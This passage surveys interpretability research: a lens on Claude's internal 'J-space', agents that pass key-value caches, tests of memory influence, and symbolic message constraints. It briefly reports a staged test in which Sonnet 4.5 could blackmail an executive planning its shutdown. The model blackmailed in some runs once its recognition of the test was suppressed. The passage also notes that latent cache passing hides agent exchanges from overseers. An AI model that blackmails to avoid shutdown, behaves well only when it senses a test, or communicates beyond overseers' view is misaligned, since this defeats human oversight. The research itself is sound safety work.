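If the J-space works as a shared channel, many parts of the network should be able to read it and write to it. Gurnee and colleagues fed lens vectors and random directions into the next layer's MLP, and in the middle layers the lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as large. The directions that single neurons write to produced no such increase. Anthropic reports that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components connect to J-space patterns as to ordinary ones. Another measure shows a much smaller preference. When neurons in the middle layers were matched against equal numbers of lens vectors and neuron directions, 60–65 per cent were closest to a lens vector, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

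The researchers also switched off the 1 per cent of attention heads that copied lens vectors most strongly and faithfully. In the layers this affected most, 67 per cent of the top 25 words in the lens stayed there, compared with 86 per cent when they switched off random heads. Reports of an injected thought fell from 54 to 9 per cent. But Claude's prediction of the next token changed in only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for random heads. These heads therefore matter more for carrying J-space content between tokens than for ordinary prediction.

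In another invited commentary, Butlin and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, question how much this shows. The lens is likely to pick out influential directions, so their wide influence may partly reflect how the researchers found them. The scores for attention heads are also averages, so a head might copy only part of the J-space. Butlin and colleagues are convinced that some representations in these models are unusually available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these form one connected stream, with shared rules for what enters it and what it affects. This distinction is sensible, because concepts could be easy to report and reuse without all passing through one mechanism. The study also doesn't show that the rest of Claude consists of separate specialist modules, as the original theory requires.

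### What the lens leaves dark

The lens can show only concepts that have a single token. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and the reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues built a variant that can show longer words, using the model's states just before it would write a given word. Replacing "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" with this method changed an answer about a composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German". But the variant sometimes shows the final answer too early and hides the steps before it.

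The readings are also unordered lists, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without any indication of how Claude relates them. The lens finds almost nothing in roughly the first third of the network, and the researchers don't know whether these early layers lack such concepts or store them in a form the lens can't detect.

Most of the model's activity lies outside the J-space, which never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's states. Of the sparse autoencoder features that do more than promote the next token, at most about 15 per cent in any layer lined up with the J-space. The rest mostly tracked syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. In a graph of the arithmetic problem, most of the influence on the answer passed outside the J-space.

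Nanda describes the lens as a way to find a model's variables, not its algorithms. It shows that Claude has reached 42 at a certain depth, but not how it multiplied 21 by 2. Gurnee and colleagues also don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

Incomplete readings can still reveal something that the output doesn't show. In a staged test, Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before Claude wrote anything. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed the vectors for such words. Recognising the test was therefore one reason for its good behaviour, though it still refused in most runs after the removal. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, as the character count does, so a reading that shows nothing harmful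 can't prove that a model is safe.

### Missing loops and the authors' replies

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, call the discovery a landmark in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They also list several differences from the brain, mainly recurrence. Loops between brain regions sustain the contents of the workspace, while Claude's layers run once per token in a fixed order.

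Gurnee and colleagues respond that a stack of layers can imitate a recurrent network for as many steps as it has layers. Claude also reads back the words it writes, which creates a slower loop. Dehaene and Naccache mention both points themselves. The slower loop is narrow because, when Claude processes a later token, each layer can retrieve earlier internal states only from the layers below it. A result from the last layer can reach the first only as a written token.

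The lack of loops makes analysis easier, because each layer needs only one lens matrix and each concept first appears at a definite depth. The lens is less reliable in looped language models, where it fails between passes.

Gurnee and colleagues added experiments in response to commentaries on a draft. Dehaene and Naccache had asked for evidence of ignition, the sudden all-or-none entry of information into the workspace. To test for this, the researchers blended the input vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the state followed the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. The part of the state outside the J-space switched too, slightly later and less sharply, so this behaviour isn't unique to the J-space.

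The commentators also thought 25 active lens vectors was a lot, since estimates of human working memory are typically three or four items. In the added tests, Claude read lists of unrelated words, and only about six of the words it had read appeared in the lens at any one time, with one or two in a single layer. With a list of animals, nearly all 80 words appeared early, including those Claude hadn't read yet. Many active vectors can therefore represent a single idea. Concepts also competed for space to some extent. When Claude had to hold a concept in mind while doing a sum, the answer appeared in the lens in 72 per cent of trials instead of 95.

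In another test, adapted from research on people, Claude read a sentence about croissants and the Louvre, which implied France, and had to name a country the sentence did not describe. Removing the "France" vector from the early part of the workspace made Claude wrongly answer "France" about five times as often. It hardly affected Claude's ability to name France when asked which country the sentence described. Claude therefore seems to need the early representation to avoid answering "France", but not to give that answer when it is correct.

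Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache expect that question to dissolve once scientists explain how conscious information is processed. Butlin and colleagues treat it as a separate question and remain highly uncertain.

Nanda reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights, so the finding isn't limited to Claude. He is less convinced by some of the detailed claims about the J-space's structure. In some of his prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. So when asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model may simply combine a general sense of "French" with "capital city", without identifying France as a separate step. In Claude, the difference in depth between the two swaps is evidence against this explanation, but that difference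 is a median over many questions and may not hold for each one.

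## Agents that pass on internal state and keep memories

Many systems connect several language models, or several copies of one, and give each its own instructions. These agents usually exchange text, which an overseer can read. In some newer systems, one agent instead gives another its key-value cache, the keys and values it stored while processing its own text. This cache is a large set of vectors, but it enters the receiving agent at a known place, so researchers can replace it, as He and Wu replaced messages in their small workspace model.

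### How one agent hands over its cache

Suppose agent A has read a warehouse's stock report, and agent B has to say which shelf holds the bolts. If they communicate in text, A writes a summary and B reads it. If they communicate by cache, a program puts A's entries in front of B's in every layer:

K_B ← [K_A ; K_B],  V_B ← [V_A ; V_B]

B then compares its queries with A's keys as well as its own, so it can retrieve what A stored about the shelf without reading the report. Copies of the same model use the same format for keys and values, so the entries need little conversion. But many models rotate each key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so if the entries move to new positions, the program has to rotate their keys to match, as Jin, Kuang and colleagues explain in *Agent Primitives* (2026).

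*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentMAS, which uses copies of one model as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Each agent takes hidden steps by feeding its final hidden state back in as input, much as Coconut does but without special training. It then passes its whole cache to the next agent, and only the solver writes text.

Cache-to-Cache (C2C), a system by Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), connects two different models that read the same input. A small trained network converts the sender's cache to the receiver's format and adds the result to the receiver's cache. Learned gates control which layers receive the addition.

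In *KVComm*, Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025) have a sender model read a document and a receiver model read the question. The sender passes the receiver the keys and values from only some layers, as few as 30 per cent. Shi and colleagues favour layers in which the question's tokens attend strongly to the document, and layers of intermediate depth.

A major attraction of passing caches instead of text is speed. When Fu and colleagues timed two small models on exam questions, communicating in text took 1.6 seconds per question, mostly to write an 80-token message, while combining caches took 0.45 seconds. Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS ran about four times as fast as agents exchanging text. Caches may also be more robust to irrelevant text. Jin and colleagues gave a model partly finished solutions to maths problems, each mixed with ten sentences from unrelated problems. The model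 solved 47 per cent of the problems when it received the solutions as text and 93 per cent when it received them as caches.

When agents pass internal state instead of text, an overseer can no longer read what the planner told the critic and look for mistakes or signs of bad intent. Fu and colleagues suggest that exposing less content could improve privacy, but it also makes the exchange harder to supervise. How much the overseer can still see depends on what the sender does before passing on its state. In C2C and KVComm the sender only reads, so the overseer can still see the text behind the cache, though not how the sender interpreted it. In LatentMAS the sender also reasons in hidden steps that produce no text.

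### Swapping one cache for another

Zou and colleagues prove that the transfer in LatentMAS is lossless, meaning that a receiver given the cache produces the same output as one given the earlier agents' outputs directly. The proof doesn't show whether the receiver needs or uses that information. Better benchmark scores don't show this either, because the extra cache might help for some reason unrelated to its content.

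To find out, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, ran the same receiver on the same questions with different caches:

- the true cache, which the sender made for that question
- a mismatched cache, which the sender made for another question
- a zeroed cache of the same size
- a random cache with the same average and spread as the true one

The effect of the caches' content is accuracy with true caches minus accuracy with mismatched ones. If a batch has caches for questions 1, 2 and 3, the mismatched condition might give them to questions 2, 3 and 1. Both conditions use the same caches, so a difference in accuracy must come from pairing each question with its own cache. Comparing true caches with zeroed ones doesn't support this conclusion, because the zeros themselves may disrupt the receiver.

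Cheng and colleagues first applied the method to LatentMAS on a task where the receiver needed facts that only the sender saw. Each question came with four made-up facts, each linking a nonsense name to a nonsense "signal word". The receiver saw one signal word and had to choose the matching name.

With the true cache, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache made from facts that didn't include the answer, it scored 23 to 25 per cent, about the same as guessing among four names. With a cache from a different question, it scored only 11 to 12 per cent because it used the wrong facts. About 64 per cent of its choices were correct for the question the cache came from. Four other models also depended strongly on the cache's content, although one of them, Mistral-Nemo-12B, reached only 84 to 86 per cent with the true cache.

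The receiver therefore uses what is in the cache, but the test doesn't show which agent matches the name to the word. The sender's cache depended on the question as well as the facts, so the sender could have found the answer and stored it there for the receiver to relay. Distinguishing relay from recombination would require a swap with three possible answers, like He and Wu's.

When Cheng and colleagues put the facts into short paragraphs, the true cache again gave a perfect score, and every other kind gave 4 to 7 per cent. The low-scoring caches failed in different ways. With mismatched caches, about 98 per cent of outputs were properly formed answers, but nearly all were wrong. With zeroed caches, about three quarters of outputs ran to the length limit without giving an answer.

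### When the receiver can manage alone

On standard benchmarks, the receiver sees the whole question and could answer it without help. Cheng and colleagues tested LatentMAS on school maths, science questions and medical exam questions, with 500 questions and five runs for each. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for two sizes of Qwen3.

| Model and test | No cache | Zeroed | Mismatched | True |
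|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, school maths | 92.4 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 90.8 |
| 4B, science | 95.6 | 95.8 | 88.1 | 88.3 |
| 8B, school maths | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| 8B, science | 96.6 | 96.2 | 97.0 | 96.6 |
| 8B, medicine | 64.2 | 60.5 | 74.8 | 75.2 |

The last two columns are nearly the same in every row. Across seven combinations of Qwen3 model and test, including two with a 14-billion-parameter model, the effect of content ranged from −0.4 to +1.5 points. Only the largest effect was clearly above zero. Random caches brought accuracy close to zero, so the cache did affect the receiver's answers.

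Failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there isn't one, so Cheng and colleagues tested whether the data ruled out an effect of 2.8 points or more in either direction. The data ruled this out for all seven Qwen3 combinations. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, Cheng and colleagues found no benefit from content but couldn't rule out an effect that large.

They chose 2.8 because Zou and colleagues report an average gain of 2.8 per cent for LatentMAS over agents that exchange text. But that gain comes from a different comparison. LatentMAS could do better than a text system even if the content of its caches adds nothing, for example because hidden steps work better for the model than written ones. The results are evidence against the idea that the thoughts passed between agents explain the gain, but they don't show whether the gain is real. The tests also left out programming, where Zou and colleagues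 report some of their largest gains, because those benchmarks had too few problems.

Builders reported gains on these kinds of benchmark and credited them to communication, though one might expect a cache to add little when the receiver can solve the problem alone.

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) found a larger effect of content in a smaller study of LatentMAS. On school maths, a message from another problem lowered the 4B model's accuracy by 6.2 points compared with no message, and the right content regained 5.2. The total effect was therefore only −1.0 points, which, taken alone, would have suggested that the channel does almost nothing. The first row of the table shows the same pattern with smaller losses and gains. That row is better evidence for school maths because it comes from 500 questions in five runs, rather than 100 questions in three.

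On competition maths, which Cheng and colleagues did not test, messages raised the 4B model's accuracy by 15.0 points. Messages from a different problem still raised it by 8.3 points, so the other 6.7 depended on content. Content may matter more when the task is hard for the receiver, but this result comes from one run on 60 problems, and the uncertainty range for the 6.7 points is 0.4 to 12.5. Zhang and Emu also let the receiver write a hidden message to itself. On school maths, the 4B model did at least as well with its own message as with the sender's, so useful content doesn't necessarily have to come from a second agent.

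### A cache from another patient's question

On the medical exam, zeroing the cache lowered the score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with the cache from a different question lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver benefited from having a cache, but hardly any of that benefit depended on the cache matching the question. The drop from zeroing is therefore not strong evidence that the sender's reasoning helped.

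Running the receiver with no cache splits the accuracy lost by zeroing the cache into three parts. Accuracy was 60.5 per cent with a zeroed cache and 64.2 per cent with none, so the zeros caused 3.7 points of the loss. A mismatched cache added another 10.6 points of accuracy, and a correctly matched cache added a further 0.4.

A cache from another patient's question helped so much partly because of formatting. Without a cache, 554 of the receiver's 2,500 outputs contained no answer that the scoring program could read, compared with 34 when it had the true cache. Among the readable outputs, the receiver was right about 82 per cent of the time without a cache and 76 per cent with one. These figures aren't a fair comparison of medical reasoning, because the unreadable outputs may have come from harder questions, but they do suggest that the cache could have helped mainly by getting the receiver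 to finish with a proper answer.

### Different results for three systems

Cheng and colleagues also tested C2C and KVComm on the task with made-up facts. All three systems used Qwen3-8B as the receiver. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

| System | True cache | Facts without the answer | Mismatched | Zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100.0 | 24.3 | 11.1 | 1.8 |
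| KVComm | 31.6 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 24.3 |
| C2C | 23.0 | 21.3 | 22.7 | 6.0 |

KVComm passed on some of the facts. Swapping content had an effect of 9 points in KVComm, compared with 89 in LatentMAS. In C2C, swapping content had no detectable effect, although zeroing the cache cut accuracy from 23 to 6 per cent. Zeroing KVComm's cache cut accuracy by only about 7 points, so an analyst who relied on zeroing alone would have concluded that C2C communicates more than KVComm, when the swaps show the reverse.

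The result for KVComm may reflect how little of the cache it sends. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, divided the cache of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into 288 groups of keys and values and zeroed all but the most useful ones. A receiver that could also see the question scored 88 per cent on school maths with 10 groups, compared with 92 per cent with all of them. A receiver that couldn't see the question still did poorly with 150 groups. KVComm sent the cache from 11 of 36 layers, or about 30 per cent of it. Shi and colleagues had found that a similar share was enough to nearly match a single model that reads everything, but their tasks didn't require matching exact nonsense words.

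The test took C2C outside its intended use, because Fu and colleagues built it for models that read the same input. Most of the gains they reported also involve a much smaller receiver, and Cheng and colleagues don't claim that those gains are false. But an experiment by Fu and colleagues suggests that most of the benefit doesn't come from a second model's knowledge. Their small receiver averaged 37.0 per cent on four benchmarks when used alone, 46.4 when connected to a copy of itself, and 48.0 when connected to a different model. Training the connecting network, or processing the question twice, could account for much of the gain from the copy.

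### Memories that last between sessions

A cache usually lasts only as long as the task, so many agents keep information for later in a separate store. After a session, a program saves notes or a full record of what happened. When a new task arrives, the program searches the store, often by comparing vectors that represent the meaning of each text, and adds the best matches to the agent's prompt.

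Suppose a bicycle shop's agent saves the note "prefers steel frames" after a chat with a customer in March. In June she asks for a touring bike, and the agent recommends a steel one. A good log can show that the note came from her fourth message in March, was retrieved by a search in June, and was in the prompt when the agent answered. But we can't tell from the log whether the note changed the recommendation, because the agent might suggest steel to anyone who wants a touring bike.

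This record is easier to read than the memory log of a differentiable neural computer because its entries are ordinary text. If the store holds only vectors, an overseer also has to decode them. In both cases, the system may read an entry without using it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents' behaviour, also distinguishes influence from support. A false memory can cause an action without being a good reason for it. None of the benchmarks catalogued in the survey tests the whole chain from source to final answer.

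Even the traceable links exist only if someone records them. In *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (2026), researchers labelled each memory with the lines of dialogue it came from, then checked whether the labelling affected the agent's answers. They found no clear change but could not rule out a shift of up to about 4 points. They also had the agent answer twice from the same memory, because answers can vary from run to run. A changed answer after a deletion means little unless answers change less often when nothing has been deleted.

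*ConMem* (2026) describes a direct test of a memory's influence. The system answers a question with and without the memory, and a judge decides whether the memory materially changed the answer and whether the change was useful, unnecessary or harmful. The comparison works only if the memory is actually off in one condition and on in the other. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) recommends checking both conditions, because an empty store also produces no recall and can make a faulty switch appear to work.

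### Deleting and swapping memories

Comparing answers with and without a memory has the same weakness as zeroing a cache, since any effect could come from the presence of extra text. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore both removed memories and changed their content. They studied four agent systems on nine sets of tasks, including web browsing, maths and household chores in a simulated home.

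The systems' memory holds raw records, which show every step of an earlier successful attempt, and condensed records, which contain a short lesson drawn from earlier attempts. Zhao and colleagues emptied records of either kind or replaced them with unrelated material. They also shuffled the steps in raw records, and corrupted the lessons in condensed ones or replaced them with meaningless symbols.

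On most tasks, agents did much worse when their raw records were emptied or came from unrelated tasks. Changes to the lessons usually made little difference. The presence of raw records doesn't explain this, because a system that stores only lessons, ReasoningBank, was also largely unaffected by what they said. Removing its lessons lowered its success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with unrelated advice or meaningless symbols had little effect and sometimes slightly improved the results.

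If the agents had recognised the unrelated advice and ignored it, they should have done about as badly as agents with no lessons at all. They did better, so some of the benefit seems to come from having a block of text in that part of the prompt, much as a cache from another patient's question helped on the medical exam. Zhao and colleagues found similar results with larger models, including Gemini 3 Pro. They suggest that many lessons are too vague to guide an action, that models rely more on what is happening in the current task than on retrieved advice, and that some tasks need no memory because the model already has enough information.

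These results rest mainly on average success rates, which can miss influence. A lesson that helps on ten tasks and hurts on ten others leaves the average unchanged. The opposing effects that Zhang and Emu measured nearly cancelled out in the same way. Success rates also don't show whether an agent reached the same result in a different way.

A more precise test would replace a memory with one that should lead to a specific different action. In the bicycle shop, an analyst could change "steel" to "aluminium" in the note and rerun the June conversation several times. If the agent now usually recommends aluminium, the note's content affected its decision. If it still recommends steel, it may have ignored the note, or a second record of the customer's preference may have outweighed it. To distinguish these two explanations, the analyst would have to find the second record and change both.

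## Requiring modules to communicate in symbols

An analyst can test an agent's notes by changing "steel" to "aluminium" because the notes consist of words. Most modules instead exchange vectors whose meanings are learned during training. A designer can prevent this with a symbolic constraint, a rule that limits messages to entries from a fixed list or to values with names. This builds symbols into the network before training, unlike methods that extract automata or code, which look for symbols afterwards. The hope is that people could then read the exchange between modules as a program that gives a causal account of how the network reaches its answers.

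### Knowing the words and knowing the rule

Suppose a driving system receives two yes-or-no messages, C₁ and C₂, and brakes if C₁ is false or C₂ is true. If C₁ means "the light is green" and C₂ means "an ambulance is coming", the car drives on only when the light is green and no ambulance is coming. If C₁ means "the light is red", the same rule sends the car through red lights. Barbiero's lecture slides *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (2025) use a similar example to distinguish two problems. A system is semantically opaque if its variables don't match human concepts, and functionally opaque if nobody can feasibly work out the rule that combines them.

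A system may also have a reliable name for every message but combine the messages in a large network, by a rule nobody has worked out. With two binary messages, an analyst can try all four combinations and write down the rule. With n messages there are 2ⁿ combinations, so 20 messages would take more than a million trials.

A 2025 paper by Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, also called *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, proposes a test for both kinds of opacity. As in causal abstraction, changes to the machine's variables and to their human translations must have matching effects. The test also applies to the rule's parameters, so a person who understands the rule should be able to predict the effect of changing them.

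All of this can hold even if the network is wrong about the world. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes knowing a model's causal structure from that structure matching reality. For example, a model might infer from a car's acceleration that the driver pressed the pedal. The model reasons from effect to cause, but people can still understand it completely.

### Rounding messages to a codebook

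Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication in Structured Architectures Enhances Generalization*, constrain the form of the messages and leave their meaning to training. They cut each message into G segments and replace every segment sᵢ with the nearest entry in a learned codebook of L vectors:

oᵢ = argminⱼ ‖sᵢ − eⱼ‖

Here oᵢ is the number of the chosen entry. Suppose the codebook holds (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a module sends (0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.7) in two segments. The receiver gets (1, 0, 0, 1), which an analyst can write as "entry 2, entry 3".

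All the modules share one codebook, which the network learns along with everything else. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training passes the gradient through as if the rounding weren't there. The loss also keeps segments and entries close together:

loss = task loss + (1/G) Σᵢ ( ‖sg(sᵢ) − e‖² + β ‖sᵢ − sg(e)‖² )

Here e is the entry chosen for segment i, and sg means that training treats the quantity in brackets as a constant. One term therefore moves the entry towards the segment, and the other, weighted by β = 0.25, moves the segment towards the entry.

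Liu and colleagues tried this in transformers, in recurrent independent mechanisms, and in graph networks, where each part represents an object and sends messages to the others. On Sort-of-CLEVR, the questions about coloured shapes also used to test SyncNet, rounding raised a transformer's accuracy from 76 to 88 per cent for questions about two objects and from 57 to 63 per cent for three. With rounding, a graph network predicted movement in eight Atari games better on average after unfamiliar starting frames, and the gain was statistically significant in five of the games. When the recurrent modules had to add up numbers followed by an unfamiliar number of blanks, rounding the messages helped more than rounding the inputs or the state updates.

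These experiments measure how well networks perform under new conditions, but don't test what the codebook's entries mean. Training doesn't fix those meanings. If we shuffled the codebook's numbering, the network would work exactly as before, and the same entry might mean different things in different segments. A finite code can also allow a huge number of messages, about 10²² in one of the paper's illustrations, which uses 15 segments and 30 entries. In the transformer, Liu and colleagues rounded the results of attention only in the last two layers, so earlier layers still exchanged ordinary vectors.

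Rounding makes experiments easier. An analyst can swap one entry for another and know that the receiver was trained on both, which isn't true of a message set to zero. Such swaps would help analysts find out what the entries mean, but they would still have to do that work.

### Codes that agents invent

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) used two recurrent networks to study what symbols come to mean when only success at a task shapes them. One network, the answerer, sees an object with one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles, such as a red filled square. The other, the questioner, can't see the object but has to name two of its properties, and only the questioner is told which two. They exchange single symbols for two rounds, and both receive a reward if the questioner gets both properties right.

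With 64 symbols each, the agents never failed on the objects they had trained on. But the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pair of symbols. Kottur and colleagues had held back a fifth of the objects from training, and on these the questioner named both properties correctly only 25.6 per cent of the time.

They then allowed three symbols for questions and twelve for answers, exactly enough for one word per property and one per value. The agents still didn't learn to use the symbols that way. The questioner used its first symbol to indicate a pair of properties, and the answerer used its two symbols jointly to pick one of 16 combinations, so its second symbol had no meaning by itself. The agents again performed perfectly in training, but the questioner got both properties right for fewer than half of the new objects.

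A readable code appeared when Kottur and colleagues limited the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. The answerer could no longer tell the rounds apart, so its symbols had to mean the same in both. The questioner now used Y to ask about shape, X for colour and Z for style. After Y, the answer 2 meant "square", and after X, the answer 4 meant "red". With this dictionary, anyone can predict the exchange about the shape and colour of a red square: Y, 2, X, 4. Accuracy on new objects rose to 74.4 per cent, and most of the remaining errors were wrong answers to the right questions. The experiment changed vocabulary and memory together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. But the earlier code had depended on memory, which let a symbol's meaning change from one round to the next.

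Symbols can also look meaningful when the receiver ignores them. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents on games in which both see the possible rewards, which change every round, then exchange symbols and act. They scored how much information an agent's symbols carried about its own next action. In games with two actions per player, the score was 0.202. It was almost the same, 0.198, when they trained other agents with every message replaced by a random symbol before it arrived. For the agents whose messages arrived intact, changing the message had almost no effect on the receiver's action in 89 per cent of two-action games and 99.9 per cent of eight-action games.

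The match between symbols and actions came from the network's layout. Each agent computed its messages and actions from the same hidden layer, so even an untrained message output scored 0.171. Using a separate network for each reduced the score to 0.028. A dictionary based on the sender's actions could therefore have been fairly accurate and still explained nothing about the receiver. Lowe and colleagues recommend changing the message and measuring the effect on the receiver's action, which is also how He and Wu tested their workspace.

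*Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020) studied a listener that keeps a belief about its surroundings. When that belief was decoded into an image, different symbols produced images of different places, such as the end of the left corridor. A separate measure showed that the listener's actions were highly sensitive to the messages. The two results together are better evidence of communication than either alone, though a decoded image has the same weakness as a probe.

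### Named operations

A designer can decide what each module is for instead of waiting for symbols to acquire meanings. In *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) built a network that answers questions about pictures using modules such as Find, Transform and Compare. To answer "How many objects are right of the blue object?", it could run Find with "blue", Transform with "right" and Answer with "how many". The modules pass one another maps of where to look in the picture. They keep these maps on a stack, a memory in which a module can reach only the most recent item.

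At every step, a controller gives each module a weight, and the network averages the modules' results using these weights, so ordinary gradient training can learn the sequence of operations. By the end of training, one module typically had more than 98 per cent of the weight at each step. Running only the top module at each step lowered accuracy by less than four points, so the sequence of top modules is close to what the network executes.

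Hu and colleagues compared their network with MAC, which also works in steps but has no named modules. They trained one version of their network with examples of good sequences of modules and another without. People looked at the networks' intermediate steps, rated how clear they were, and guessed whether the final answer was right. Random guesses would be correct half the time.

| Network | Correct answers | Clarity, from 1 to 4 | Correct guesses by people |
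|---|---|---|---|
| Named modules, with example sequences | 96.5% | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 |
| Named modules, without examples | 93.0% | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 |
| MAC | 98.9% | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 |

Naming the modules lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points and made the steps seem much clearer. The evidence that it helped people predict the network is weak, because the uncertainty ranges overlap. People were worst at predicting the failures of the version they rated clearest. Hu and colleagues suspect that this version had learned to imitate the example sequences without using them to solve the problem.

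The names may also leave out part of what a module receives. The word "blue" reaches Find as a weighted average of LSTM states, each of which can contain information from the whole question. Similar mixing made the memory logs of the differentiable neural computer hard to interpret. A direct test would be to replace Find's map with one that marks the red object and check whether the network then counts the objects to the right of the red object.

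### Named values and logical rules

A concept bottleneck model names the values that one network passes to another. The first network predicts concepts such as "has black wings" from a picture of a bird, and the second predicts the species from those concepts. People label the concepts in the training data, so each concept's intended meaning is known from the start. If the model gets a concept wrong, a person can correct it and see whether the prediction changes.

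The second network can still be functionally opaque, so some designs replace it with logical rules. Barbiero works through one called Concept-Based Memory Reasoning. Suppose the model gives three concepts probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, and selects the rule "not C₁, and C₂" from a learned rulebook. The rule requires C₁ to be false and C₂ to be true and ignores C₃, so the score is

(1 − 0.2) × 0.9 × 1 = 0.72

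Because the rulebook is finite, one can check whether a safety property holds for every rule in it.

However, a neural network (the selector) chooses the rule, and it has access to the original input. If the rulebook contains both "C₁" and "not C₁", the selector can produce either answer, whatever the value of C₁, by choosing between them. The rule would then describe the last step correctly, but the selector would have determined the answer. Barbiero lists the design's ability to represent anything an ordinary network can as an advantage, but much of that power comes from the selector, which doesn't use named concepts. An analyst could measure the selector's influence by holding the concepts fixed and changing the rule, then holding the rule fixed and changing the concepts.

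Barbiero and colleagues make a similar design sound easy to understand by comparing it to a thermostat with 365 knobs, only one of which works each day, and a light that shows which one. Today's knob is easy to use, but predicting which knob will work tomorrow requires knowing how the light works.

### Information hidden in named values

Most concept bottlenecks pass on probabilities, and these can carry more than their names suggest. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of telling cats from dogs using only "fur" and "tail", which both animals have. If the model gives fur 0.92 and tail 0.90 for cats, and the reverse for dogs, it has recognised both concepts correctly every time. But the next network can tell the animals apart by checking which number is larger. This is called leakage, and *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection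 and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the label, c the yes-or-no concepts, ĉ the probabilities, and H the remaining uncertainty. If cats and dogs are equally common, the yes-or-no values leave one bit of uncertainty and the probabilities leave none. The leak is then one bit, which is the entire answer.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) showed this on artificial data in which the concepts were unrelated to the label. A model that used probabilities still classified well, while one that used yes-or-no values did little better than guessing.

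Havasi and colleagues measured the problem on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts. "Soft" models pass on a probability for each concept, while "hard" models pass on a yes or no.

| Model | All 112 concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, concepts and species weighted equally in training | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, concepts given 1/100 of the weight | 0.1% | 82.1% |
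| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, each concept predicted in turn | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The 0.1 per cent is less bad than it sounds, because a model that got 94 per cent of individual concepts right would get all 112 right in only about one picture in a thousand if its errors were independent. The results of corrections are better evidence. When Havasi and colleagues replaced the soft models' concept values with the true ones, the models trained jointly on concepts and species got worse at naming birds, because the correction erased the hidden information they relied on.

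### Repairs and what they cost

Switching to yes-or-no values removes the difference between 0.92 and 0.90, but it also removes useful information about which concepts go together. To remedy this, the model in the last row of the table predicts each concept from the picture and the concepts already predicted, so "fur" can rule out "scales". This brought species accuracy within a point of the best soft model, and corrections worked better than in any other design tested. But on a set of hospital records, each round of training took 173 seconds instead of 27.

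Yes-or-no values can still leak information. According to *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), leakage may occur whatever form the concepts take, and *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes irrelevant concepts as one route. For example, a model could learn to switch on "has scales" for dogs but not for cats, so the value would be discrete but mislabeled.

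Even a model without leakage fails if its concepts don't contain enough information. For this case, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of yes-or-no variables without names, 100 of them for the birds. They also defined a completeness score:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

C is the share of the available information about the label that the named concepts contain, and x is the input. If the concepts contain three of the four available bits, C is 0.75.

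When only some of the concepts were available, the side channel restored the accuracy that soft models get by leaking. Corrections also remained effective, although *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* describes side channels as sacrificing both interpretability and the ability to correct a model. The design keeps the 100 variables separate from the named concepts, so a user can run the model without them and see how much of its accuracy depends on them, but it doesn't explain what they mean.

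### Should all leakage go?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete in practice, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will be inaccurate. Espinosa Zarlenga cares instead about whether the model still responds properly when someone corrects a concept, so he adds a term to the training loss that measures the model's error after setting every concept to its true value.

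He tested this on birds with only 22 concepts. A model with 500 additional unnamed values identified 73.3 per cent of the birds, compared with 47.6 per cent for a model without leakage. It predicted the concepts about as well as the other model, and its accuracy improved when people corrected them. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five values with the largest weights. Without the extra loss term, the average was 2.0.

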